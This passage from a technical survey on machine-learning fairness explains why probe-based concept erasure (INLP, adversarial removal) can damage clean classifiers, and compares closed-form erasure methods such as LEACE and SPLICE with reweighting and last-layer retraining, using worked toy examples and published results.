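A clean profession classifier looks only at the second coordinate. It classified all five points correctly before the projection, but it now gets (4, 2) wrong, because the task coordinate has changed from 2 to −0.64. In terms of the original features, its score has become

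0.64·task − 0.48·concept.

The classifier ignored gender until INLP tried to remove gender.

The problem does not show up in the training data. The task coordinate keeps its sign on all four training points, so training accuracy stays at 100%. The projected points lie on a single line, and a logistic regression trained to predict gender from them gets exactly half of them right. INLP therefore stops, and the removal appears to have worked. Refitting the profession classifier doesn't help, because only one direction is left. A second round of INLP would remove that direction and map every point to (0, 0).

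### Theorem 3.2

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. Their Theorem 3.2 makes the same assumptions as the lemma, including a frozen and disentangled representation, and considers a task classifier that stays fixed while INLP changes its input. The theorem has two parts:

1. *Damage in the first round.* If the probe uses both concept and task features, the projection mixes them. Each new task feature can depend on the old concept features, and the reverse. If the probe uses task features alone, the projection damages these and leaves the concept untouched. Later rounds cannot undo either kind of damage.
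2. *Eventual collapse.* Each round shortens the feature vectors, as long as the new probe's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the original vectors have a component along it. After enough rounds, nothing is left.

Kumar and colleagues consider a probe that uses only task features very unlikely, so mixing is the main concern. Its size is easy to calculate. Split the probe's direction into a concept part and a task part, ŵ = [ŵ_con, ŵ_task], and let the clean task classifier have weights v on the task features. After the projection, its weights on the original features are

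−(v·ŵ_task)ŵ_con on the concept,

v − (v·ŵ_task)ŵ_task on the task.

The concept weight is zero only if the probe does not use the concept or if its task part is perpendicular to v. A probe with a small task part therefore causes only slight damage in the first round.

The damage is permanent because the projection makes inputs that differ only along ŵ identical. A projection that removes exactly the right direction is also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not show that INLP has done harm. The harm depends on whether enough of the task features survive. A refitted task classifier can still be clean if it uses only task directions perpendicular to ŵ_task. No such direction exists when there is only one task feature, but when there are several hundred, the first round removes only one direction and refitting may repair most of the damage.

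The collapse depends on how long INLP runs. If the concept is correlated with the task, the stopping rule in step 3 tends to keep INLP running too long. For example, if gender is correlated with profession, a probe can still predict gender from the features that predict profession, even after INLP has removed every gender feature. INLP can then satisfy its stopping rule only by removing those features too.

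### Probing within one class

Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this problem by training the probe in each round on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses. Profession is then constant, so the probe cannot use it to predict gender.

This works in the four-point example. The two points with a positive profession label, (1, 2) and (−4, 2), have the same task coordinate, so a max-margin probe with an intercept separates them using gender alone. Without an intercept, the probe would again be (0.4, 0.3). In real data, task features also vary within a class, so the lemma can still apply. For example, some biographies of nurses are more typical than others.

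Their experiments with this refinement still suggest that INLP removed task information. They predicted the sentiment of tweets and treated the author's race, inferred from dialect, as the concept. They varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English and used the complementary share for negative tweets. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialect groups in the share of tweets classified correctly, among tweets with the same true sentiment.

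| Share | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gap before INLP | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gap after INLP | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, because race was a useful feature on these data. But at a share of 0.8, the correlation had raised accuracy by only 8 points over the uncorrelated case, and INLP lowered it by 17. Most of that loss came after the first 180 rounds, during which accuracy fell very little and the gap narrowed greatly.

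In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted 28 professions from online biographies. With features from the language model BERT, INLP with 300 probes roughly halved the gender gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In a simpler classifier based on word counts, the words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but "specializes" and "practices" were also high on the list, though they seem more related to profession than to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations may be the reason.

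### Adversarial removal

*Adversarial removal* trains the encoder and the probe against each other. The probe tries to predict the concept from the encoder's output. The encoder tries to make the task classifier's loss small and the probe's loss large, so its objective is

task loss − probe loss.

In practice, a layer between the encoder and the probe reverses the sign of the probe's gradient. Ideally, the trained encoder's output contains the task features but not the concept.

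The method seems to require a trainable encoder. To analyse it on a frozen representation, Kumar and colleagues put a trainable linear map on top of the frozen features z and train the task classifier and the probe on the map's output. The desired map drops the concept features. Theorem 3.3 assumes the conditions of Lemma B.1, under which the task classifier can increase its margin by using the concept. There is then another map that keeps some of the concept features, gives the task classifier a larger margin than the desired map does, and leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged.

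A linear task classifier uses only one direction of the map's output, so the proof treats the output as a single number, ζ, and the probe as a multiple of ζ. Both maps let the task classifier label every training example correctly, so each example's ζ has the same sign under both maps. The probe's prediction depends only on this sign, so its accuracy is the same under both maps.

To see this on the four points, swap the roles back, so that the first coordinate is the task and the second is the concept. For (1, 2), (4, −2), (−1, −2) and (−4, 2), the desired map ζ = task gives 1, 4, −1 and −4, with a margin of 1. The map

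ζ = 0.8·task + 0.6·concept

gives 2, 2, −2 and −2, with a margin of 2. In both cases, a probe that predicts the concept from the sign of ζ is right half the time.

A more powerful probe would make things worse here. Under the second map, each value of ζ is shared by one example with a positive concept label and one with a negative label, so no probe can exceed 50% accuracy. Under the desired map, the four examples have four different values, so a nonlinear probe could recover the concept perfectly. The adversary would therefore push the encoder towards the second map, which uses the concept. That map gives −0.4 on the new point (1, −2), so the task classifier gets it wrong.

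Adversarial training uses the loss, which can differ even when accuracy is equal. The second part of the theorem covers the combined objective, but it needs stronger assumptions. The concept and task labels must agree on the margin points of the clean task classifier. The concept features of these points must also predict the task label more strongly than the concept features of the probe's margin points predict the concept, after scaling by the probe's weight. Under these assumptions, tilting the desired map slightly towards the concept improves the combined objective, so training that started at the desired map would move away from it.

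### Starting from a clean classifier

Nobody knows which features an ordinary classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether a removal method has deleted the right ones. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from classifiers that they had trained to be clean, using only examples that shared a single value of the concept. They trained the reference classifier in the spuriousness score the same way. A good removal method should not change a clean classifier's accuracy.

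They ran INLP on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Length |

For the first three, they used the language model RoBERTa as the encoder and fine-tuned it on each dataset. Synthetic-Text is the synthetic dataset from the previous section. They varied κ, the share of examples in which the concept and task labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards, and kept the task classifier fixed during INLP.

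On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% for every value of κ, and fell faster at higher κ. On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing for every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60% whenever the concept and the task were correlated.

The fall on the real datasets could have two causes, which these experiments don't separate. The probe may use task features that it does not need, as Lemma 3.1 predicts. It may also use them because they are informative, either once INLP has removed the better concept features or because the concept features were imperfect to begin with. The Synthetic-Text result at κ = 0.5 is closer to a test of the lemma, since the concept features could predict the concept perfectly and the task label gave no information about it. Even there, the result after many rounds is only weak evidence about the first probe.

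Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to drop can leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than the original did. On Synthetic-Text with κ = 0.8, where the concept is length, accuracy started to drop around the seventh projection. By then, ΔProb, the change in predicted probability when the concept is edited in the input, had risen to about 25%, higher than for the original classifier. The spuriousness score of the probes also rose close to its maximum of 1 in the early rounds, at every level of correlation, which means that the probes relied heavily on task features.

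This seems to conflict with Ravfogel and colleagues' tweet experiment, in which INLP narrowed the gap between the groups. But their classifier used race from the start, and they refitted its last layer after the projection, so INLP can reduce a classifier's reliance on a concept in one case and introduce it in another.

### Adversarial training on the same datasets

Kumar and colleagues also compared adversarial removal with ordinary training over 20 passes through the data. They tried several strengths for the adversary and chose the one that removed the concept most effectively. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal gave a lower spuriousness score than ordinary training at every level of correlation, but the score was still well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other three datasets. On Synthetic-Text, ordinary training had already produced a score of zero, and adversarial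 training raised it.

They then applied the method to a clean MultiNLI classifier. The classifier's spuriousness score stayed low for the first six iterations and rose from the seventh, whatever the value of κ. The theorem assumes a frozen representation, but they trained the whole encoder in these experiments, so the failure is not limited to frozen representations.

After adversarial training on MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy levelled off well above 50% and was higher when κ was higher. This result is consistent with either success or failure, since the probe may be using only task features, but an encoder that keeps the concept can give the same accuracy. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that new probes could often recover an attribute after adversarial training, and counted this as a failure of removal. Kumar and colleagues object that a classifier need not use everything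 its input contains.

### Amnesic probing

INLP can also be used to test which properties a model uses. In *amnesic probing*, researchers remove a property from the representation and check whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, they conclude that the model was using the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *Amnesic Probing* because a probe's accuracy shows only that a property is present. They applied it to BERT, which predicts words from its features with about 94% accuracy when it can see them.

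A drop in accuracy may simply mean that INLP has removed too much, so they added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the model the correct value of the removed property and retrains the word-prediction layer, to see whether this restores accuracy. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, in percent, for five grammatical or semantic properties:

| Property | Directions removed | After INLP | After random removal | With the labels returned |
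|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties for this task but not phrase boundaries, even though a probe could predict where phrases start with 85% accuracy. Some of the restored values exceed 94% because the labels and extra training improve even an unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

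The first row is close to the collapse described in Theorem 3.2 because BERT's feature vectors have only 768 dimensions. When the word to be predicted was hidden, INLP ran long enough to remove all 768. Accuracy was 4.67% whether the removed directions came from probes or were random.

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues show that amnesic probing can produce false positives. Their input classifiers did not use the concept, but INLP still lowered the classifiers' accuracy. The basic rule treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that a classifier uses the concept, so applying it here would lead to the wrong conclusion.

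The two controls don't necessarily prevent this. In the earlier example, where gender is the first coordinate and profession the second, projecting out the probe's direction lowers the clean profession classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75% on the eight points with a gender value of ±1 or ±4 and a profession value of ±2. If the representation also had hundreds of other coordinates that the classifier ignores, removing one random direction would hardly change its scores, so the first control would make gender appear to matter.

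For the second control, let r = −0.6·gender + 0.8·profession be the remaining coordinate, and let c = ±1 be the gender label. The sign of r + c gives the right profession for all eight points, so returning the label restores accuracy to 100%. This happens because the label helps undo the mixing of gender and profession in r. The clean classifier fails the basic test, and both controls appear to confirm that it used gender, even though it did not.

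Elazar and colleagues recognise this possibility. They note that INLP may remove unrelated properties, that returning the labels can make up for this loss, and that probes may rely on spuriously correlated features. They therefore advise caution in drawing causal conclusions. This objection applies less to their finding about phrase boundaries, because removing that information did not lower accuracy.

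### A sanity check, and later methods

Kumar and colleagues propose a test that any removal method should pass. Given a clean classifier, the method should not produce one that uses the concept. INLP and adversarial removal both fail this test. A method that does nothing would pass it, so Kumar and colleagues also recommend measuring the final classifier's spuriousness score.

Their theorems assume frozen, disentangled features. Their experiments drop these assumptions but cover only two families of methods. They conjecture that any other probe-based method will fail in similar ways. As alternatives, they suggest training on pairs of examples that differ only in the concept, or placing fairness requirements on the classifier's predictions instead of its features.

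*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the word-vector space less. This projection avoids the slow collapse and does not require a trained probe.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) responds to the criticism that repeated projection shrinks the features to zero. It replaces the linear probe with a neural network and moves each feature vector along the network's gradient to a point where the network can no longer predict the concept's value. According to the paper, this does not reduce the rank of the representation. But the method still depends on a trained probe to locate the concept, so it may also alter task features. If the probe relies partly on those features, its gradient will point partly along them.

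## Erasing a concept in closed form when it is correlated with the task

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which erases a concept with a single edit calculated from the means and covariances of the features. It does not require training a probe to find the concept first.

### What LEACE guarantees

Features *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This must hold for every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared error.

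Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between every feature and the concept. For a categorical concept, this means that the average feature vector is the same in every category. When these averages are equal and the loss is convex, no linear predictor of the concept can beat the best constant predictor. This is because replacing each example's score with the average score in its category cannot raise the expected loss. A linear predictor's average score depends only on the average features, so the replacement gives every example the same score.

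Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the features least, measured by mean squared distance. It whitens the features, removes the directions that covary with the concept, and then undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − a · [w·(z − μ)] / (w·a),

where μ is the mean of the features, a is the vector of their covariances with the concept, and w = Cov(z)⁻¹a.

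The vector w in LEACE points in the same direction as a least-squares probe. Lemma 3.1 does not apply to this probe because it is not a max-margin probe. LEACE moves the features along a, whereas INLP moves them along the probe's own direction. A task classifier with weights v therefore keeps all its scores if v·a = 0, that is, if its score is uncorrelated with the concept. This holds even if w puts weight on task features.

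LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. When they repeated the amnesic probing experiment, erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. Even with LEACE, though, damage does not prove that a model used the concept, because the edit also changes a clean classifier whose score is correlated with the concept.

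### The four points again

The calculation below applies the LEACE formula to the four points from the previous section, with the concept (gender) as the first coordinate, z₁, and the task (profession) as the second, z₂. This calculation is not from the LEACE paper.

If the four groups are the same size, the covariance vector is a = (2.5, 0). LEACE moves the points only along the concept axis, so it leaves the task coordinate unchanged. INLP's first projection damaged this coordinate on the same data.

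Now suppose that the majority, where concept and task agree, outnumbers the minority 9 to 1. The covariances become a = (1.3, 1.6), because the task coordinate now also varies with the concept. LEACE replaces the task coordinate with

0.52z₂ − 0.64z₁.

| Point | Share of the data | Task score, equal groups | Task score, 9:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 45% | 2 | 0.40 |
| (−1, −2) | 45% | −2 | −0.40 |
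| (4, −2) | 5% | −2 | −3.60 |
| (−4, 2) | 5% | 2 | 3.60 |
| (4, 2), not in training | – | 2 | −1.52 |

The shares are for the 9:1 case. The clean profession classifier, which used only z₂, now depends on gender and misclassifies the new point. As with INLP, this error does not show up in the training data, because all four training points keep their signs.

The erased features still contain information about gender that a linear rule can use. The sign of the new task score matches gender for 90% of the examples, compared with 50% for constant guessing. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. A logistic regression trained to predict gender from the erased features would learn weights of zero.

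### Two meanings of "clean"

So far, "clean" has meant that a classifier puts zero weight on the concept's features. LEACE instead makes a classifier's score uncorrelated with the concept. These two properties conflict when the task label is correlated with the concept, because a clean classifier that predicts every label correctly then makes predictions that are also correlated with the concept.

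He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of this conflict for linear scores. Let β be the difference between the two concept groups in the share of positive task labels. In the 9:1 example, the shares are 90% and 10%, so β = 0.8. Suppose that a score depends on the concept only through the task, with an average of m₊ for positive examples and m₋ for negative ones, whatever their concept. The average scores of the two concept groups then differ by

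β(m₊ − m₋).

LEACE makes this difference zero. If β is not zero, then either m₊ = m₋ and the average score does not separate the task classes, or the averages depend on the concept as well as the task. The table shows the second outcome, since the score among positive examples is 0.40 for one gender and 3.60 for the other.

The table also shows that the conflict need not reduce accuracy on the training data. Some loss is unavoidable if the predicted labels, not just the average scores, must be independent of the concept. At 9:1, a classifier would then have to predict "positive" equally often in two groups whose true rates are 90% and 10%. Because these rates are 80 points apart, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 80%, which limits its overall accuracy to 60%.

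Linear erasure can worsen task performance in practice, as He et al. found with chest X-rays. They used frozen encoders to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and chose the presence of a chest tube as the concept to erase. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the two are strongly correlated (β ≈ 0.77). For their main encoder, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73% of this loss came from comparisons between X-rays with and without a tube. After erasure, treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

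Even after LEACE, attackers could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771 among X-rays with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before erasure. LEACE makes the average features of X-rays with and without tubes equal over the whole dataset, but these averages can still differ within each diagnosis.

To fix this, He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which removes the covariance with the concept separately within each task class. On the four points, each class has a constant task coordinate, so the method removes only the concept direction and leaves the task score unchanged at any group ratio. On the X-rays, it raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865, and tubes within a diagnosis remained about as detectable as with LEACE (0.767).

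TC-LEACE is designed to keep whatever the task reveals about the concept, so it suits a user who wants a clean classifier better than one who wants equal average scores. Its advantage also depends on a strong correlation between the concept and the task. In a test on 85 pairs of attributes from face photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the main predicted effect, a reduction in the harm from erasure, was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE can also still remove some task features if they vary with the concept within a class, as with the blurry and unmistakable birds.

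When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT features of biographies, an existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased features raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier could still use differences between men and women within a profession.

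### Preserving the task's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the loss of task information by adding a second constraint. Their projection, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), removes all covariance between the features and the concept while leaving the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. Of all the projections that do both, it changes the features least. Such a projection exists for a binary task and concept as long as their covariance vectors with the features are not parallel.

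Preserving the covariance does not make a classifier clean. In the 9:1 example, SPLICE turns the task coordinate into

1.44z₂ − 1.78z₁,

which is just LEACE's version multiplied by about 2.8. It gives the new point (4, 2) a score of −4.22, which is still wrong. The covariance with the task is back at its original value, but the classifier depends on gender in the same proportion as before.

This is a case of Theorem 2 in the paper, which applies to any two projections that discard the same directions, even if they send the features to different places. If the last layer is then refitted without a penalty, and the loss has a unique minimiser, both projections lead to the same predictions. This is because both let the classifier choose from the same rules, namely every linear function of z that does not change along the discarded directions. LEACE and SPLICE discard the same directions, so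 they give the same predictions after refitting under these conditions.

The theorem requires a unique minimiser, and the logistic loss has none on linearly separable data. Training then approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on the length of the weight vector, and the length required can differ between projections. Suppose one projection sets the concept coordinate to zero and another fills it with a copy of a task feature. With the copy, a classifier can split its weight on that feature over two coordinates, which reduces the norm required by a factor of √2. The max-margin classifier may therefore rely on the feature more. So when the core features separate the training data, the two projections can give different results even without an explicit penalty.

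Holstege and colleagues expect SPLICE to help when the last layer is refitted with a penalty or not refitted at all. They tested refitting with a penalty on biographies and toxic comments. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on test data without the correlation.

For the second case, they edited the last layer of Llama language models and measured how strongly a profession's stereotype, or its actual gender (as in "waitress"), affected the odds of the next word being "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before the edit and by about 0.8 after either method. The factor for actual gender was 15.71 before the edit, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the factors for actual gender were 19.02, 7.68 and 13.43. SPLICE kept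 more of this useful effect than LEACE but did not keep it constant. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance improves results.

Another approach is to separate the concept from the task before erasing the concept. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much harder the task becomes to predict when LEACE erases the concept, and train a transformation of the features that reduces this interference. Applying existing erasure methods after the transformation raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with a similar amount of the concept still recoverable. This suggests that much of the usual damage to the task comes from how the features mix it with the concept. However, transforming the features cannot change the correlation between the task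 labels and the concept labels.

### The limits of complete erasure

LEACE protects only against linear predictors. In the experiments on face photographs, He and colleagues tested classifiers trained to recover the concept after LEACE. On new images, linear classifiers did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Complete erasure would make the features statistically independent of the concept, so that no predictor could recover it.

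*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information such features can keep. Let X be the original features, Z the erased ones and A the concept. If Z is computed from X alone and is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the mutual information between Z and X, or how much information the erased features carry about the originals. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. The two are equal if the erased features and the concept together are enough to reconstruct the originals.

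If some of the concept may leak, the bound becomes a range. To keep u bits of information about X, the smallest possible leakage ε(u) satisfies

max(0, u − H(X | A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X)/H(X).

For example, eight equally likely words, four male and four female, carry 3 bits of information, and complete erasure can keep at most 2 bits. Keeping 2.5 bits would leak at least 0.5 bits about gender, and the best method would leak no more than about 0.83. The paper's bounds assume a finite set of possible feature vectors, each belonging to only one concept group, and may not be achievable for every dataset.

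The one bit lost out of three can include information that the task needs. The same argument applied to a task label Y gives I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A). If the task and the concept are both evenly split and agree in 90% of examples, the erased features can carry at most 0.47 of the label's 1 bit. At 55% agreement, the limit is 0.99 bits, so a weak correlation lowers it very little.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce features that are independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original features from the encoder's output and the concept label. If the independence is exact and the reconstruction perfect, the encoder's output reaches the upper bound, containing all the information that complete erasure allows.

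Their theory assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content, which they call U. Without this assumption, the bound still holds but falls to H(U) − I(U; A), so erasing the concept must also remove some of the content. Simai and colleagues varied the dependence in a simulation and found that small departures from independence made erasure only slightly worse, as the 55% example suggests. Their practical training method is not guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions, even when the concept and U are independent.

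### When deleting a useless feature lowers accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even if the core features stay intact and the spurious feature adds no information to them. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear regression with more features than training examples. In their setting, the target y and the spurious feature s are both exact linear functions of the core features, and the trained model has the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data.

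Their simplest example has two core features and the target

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂.

The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0), and the model ignores z₂. With s, the model can reduce the norm from 2 to √2 by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

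If α is between 0 and 4, this is closer to the truth than ignoring z₂, and deleting s makes the predictions worse. If α is below 0 or above 4, deleting s improves them.

Since s depends only on the core features, a clean model could also make the better prediction. Training doesn't find that model because a single example gives no information about z₂. The damage comes from the preference for small weights, not from a lack of information in the core features. Khani and Liang also show that this problem can still occur with balanced data, in which the target and the spurious feature are independent.

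They found similar effects in neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings:

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
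| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

After deletion, average accuracy fell by 1 point but accuracy in the worst group rose by almost 26 points, so whether deletion did harm depends on which measure matters more. In another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which is consistent with missing data as the cause.

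Khani and Liang recover most of the lost average accuracy with unlabelled examples. They first train a model that uses the spurious feature and use it to label these examples. They then train a second model, without the feature, on both the original and the newly labelled examples. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. On the photographs, the second model reached 83.2% accuracy on average and 58.7% in the earrings-only group.

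Deleting one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a second regression example with one training point, two spurious features each get a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1.

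## Reweighting the data and retraining the last layer

*Reweighting* changes how much each training example counts instead of removing features. It multiplies each example's loss by a positive number, usually a larger one for smaller groups. In Waterbirds, for example, giving each of the 56 waterbirds on land a weight of about 62 would give them the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

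### Why the weights wear off

On separable data, the effect of the loss weights disappears if training runs long enough, because the classifier approaches the max-margin solution. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that this solution depends only on where the training points lie, so neither reweighting nor duplicating them can change it.

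The exponential loss shows what happens during training. An example with weight q and score s on its correct side has the loss

q·exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln q)),

so the weight works like a deduction of ln q from the score. Even a weight of 256 deducts only about 5.5. This is a lot at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. But on separable data the scores grow without limit, and the deduction becomes insignificant.

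Reweighting can therefore correct statistical skew but not geometric skew. In the four-point square with a 90% majority, weighting minority examples ninefold makes the two groups count equally, and the classifier's weight on the spurious feature stays at zero throughout training. In the dataset of blurry and unmistakable birds, by contrast, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs a norm of 1 to separate all the examples but only 1/4 to separate the minority. With any positive example weights, training eventually converges to the direction (0.4, 0.3), which uses the background.

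Byrd and Lipton tested whether weights also lose their effect during training in neural networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. For each of 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine networks. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time.

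The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore matter in practice because training stops early. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

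Discarding examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. This fits the theory, because deleting a margin point removes a constraint. Removing majority examples can lower the norm that core features need, which reduces geometric skew. A penalty on the squared length of the model's weights also restored some of the effect of reweighting, probably because it keeps the scores finite, so the deduction of ln q remains noticeable. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of reweighting then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty.

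### Choosing weights for a last layer

When only the last layer is trained, there are often fewer features than examples, but not many times fewer. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) work out the best weights for this case. Their model has d features and n examples, with δ = d/n between 0 and 1. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, and the loss is the squared error. The positive class is rarer and makes up a share π₊ of the examples, while the negative class makes up a share π₋. The weights apply to classes, although Stromberg and colleagues say groups fit into the same framework.

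The aim is to make the error in the worse class as small as possible. If δ is below 2π₊, and giving a class more weight always lowers its error, the best weight on the minority class relative to the majority simplifies to

ρ = (2π₋ − δ)/(2π₊ − δ).

As δ approaches zero, the best weight approaches the usual ratio of class sizes. For a minority of 20%, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.4, the number of features reaches twice the number of minority examples. From that point on, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal, and the minority always has the higher one.

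The exact weight may matter less than keeping all the data. With a 20% minority, δ = 0.2 and μ of length 2, the paper's equations give a worst-class error of 5.65% for a weight of 4 and 5.51% for the best weight, 7. Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal raises the error to 9.12%, because the classifier then has only 40% of the data. Discarding data is more useful when the data are separable and the weights lose their effect.

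Stromberg and colleagues saw the same trend when they retrained the last layer of image classifiers. The fewer examples they used, the more weight the minority class needed.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

The method of Kirichenko and colleagues, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), changes the data only for the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the original data. This requires no group labels.
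2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these examples, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an *ℓ1 penalty*). This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

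The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it using half of the held-out data, then refitted the classifier on all of that data.

They compared DFR with ordinary training and *group DRO*, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the data. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims.

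| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three of the four datasets, even though it needs group labels only for the held-out data. It loses about 4 points of average accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This is expected because background and gender help predict the labels on data like the training set.

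Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to compare what different networks had learned. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained both last layers on balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. Networks trained the ordinary way had evidently learned the core features about as well as the others, and the robust methods mainly improved how the last layer weighted those features. The choice of pretrained network made more difference, and with a stronger one, ordinary training followed by DFR reached 97% on Waterbirds.

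An experiment in the opposite direction supports the same conclusion. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with group DRO and reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy. When they froze its encoder and fitted a new last layer to the original, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got with an ordinary encoder. They raised this to 64.1% by adding a penalty during the encoder's training that pulled together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. An encoder can therefore make a biased last layer less harmful, but group DRO alone hardly did so here.

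### How this fits with the impossibility results

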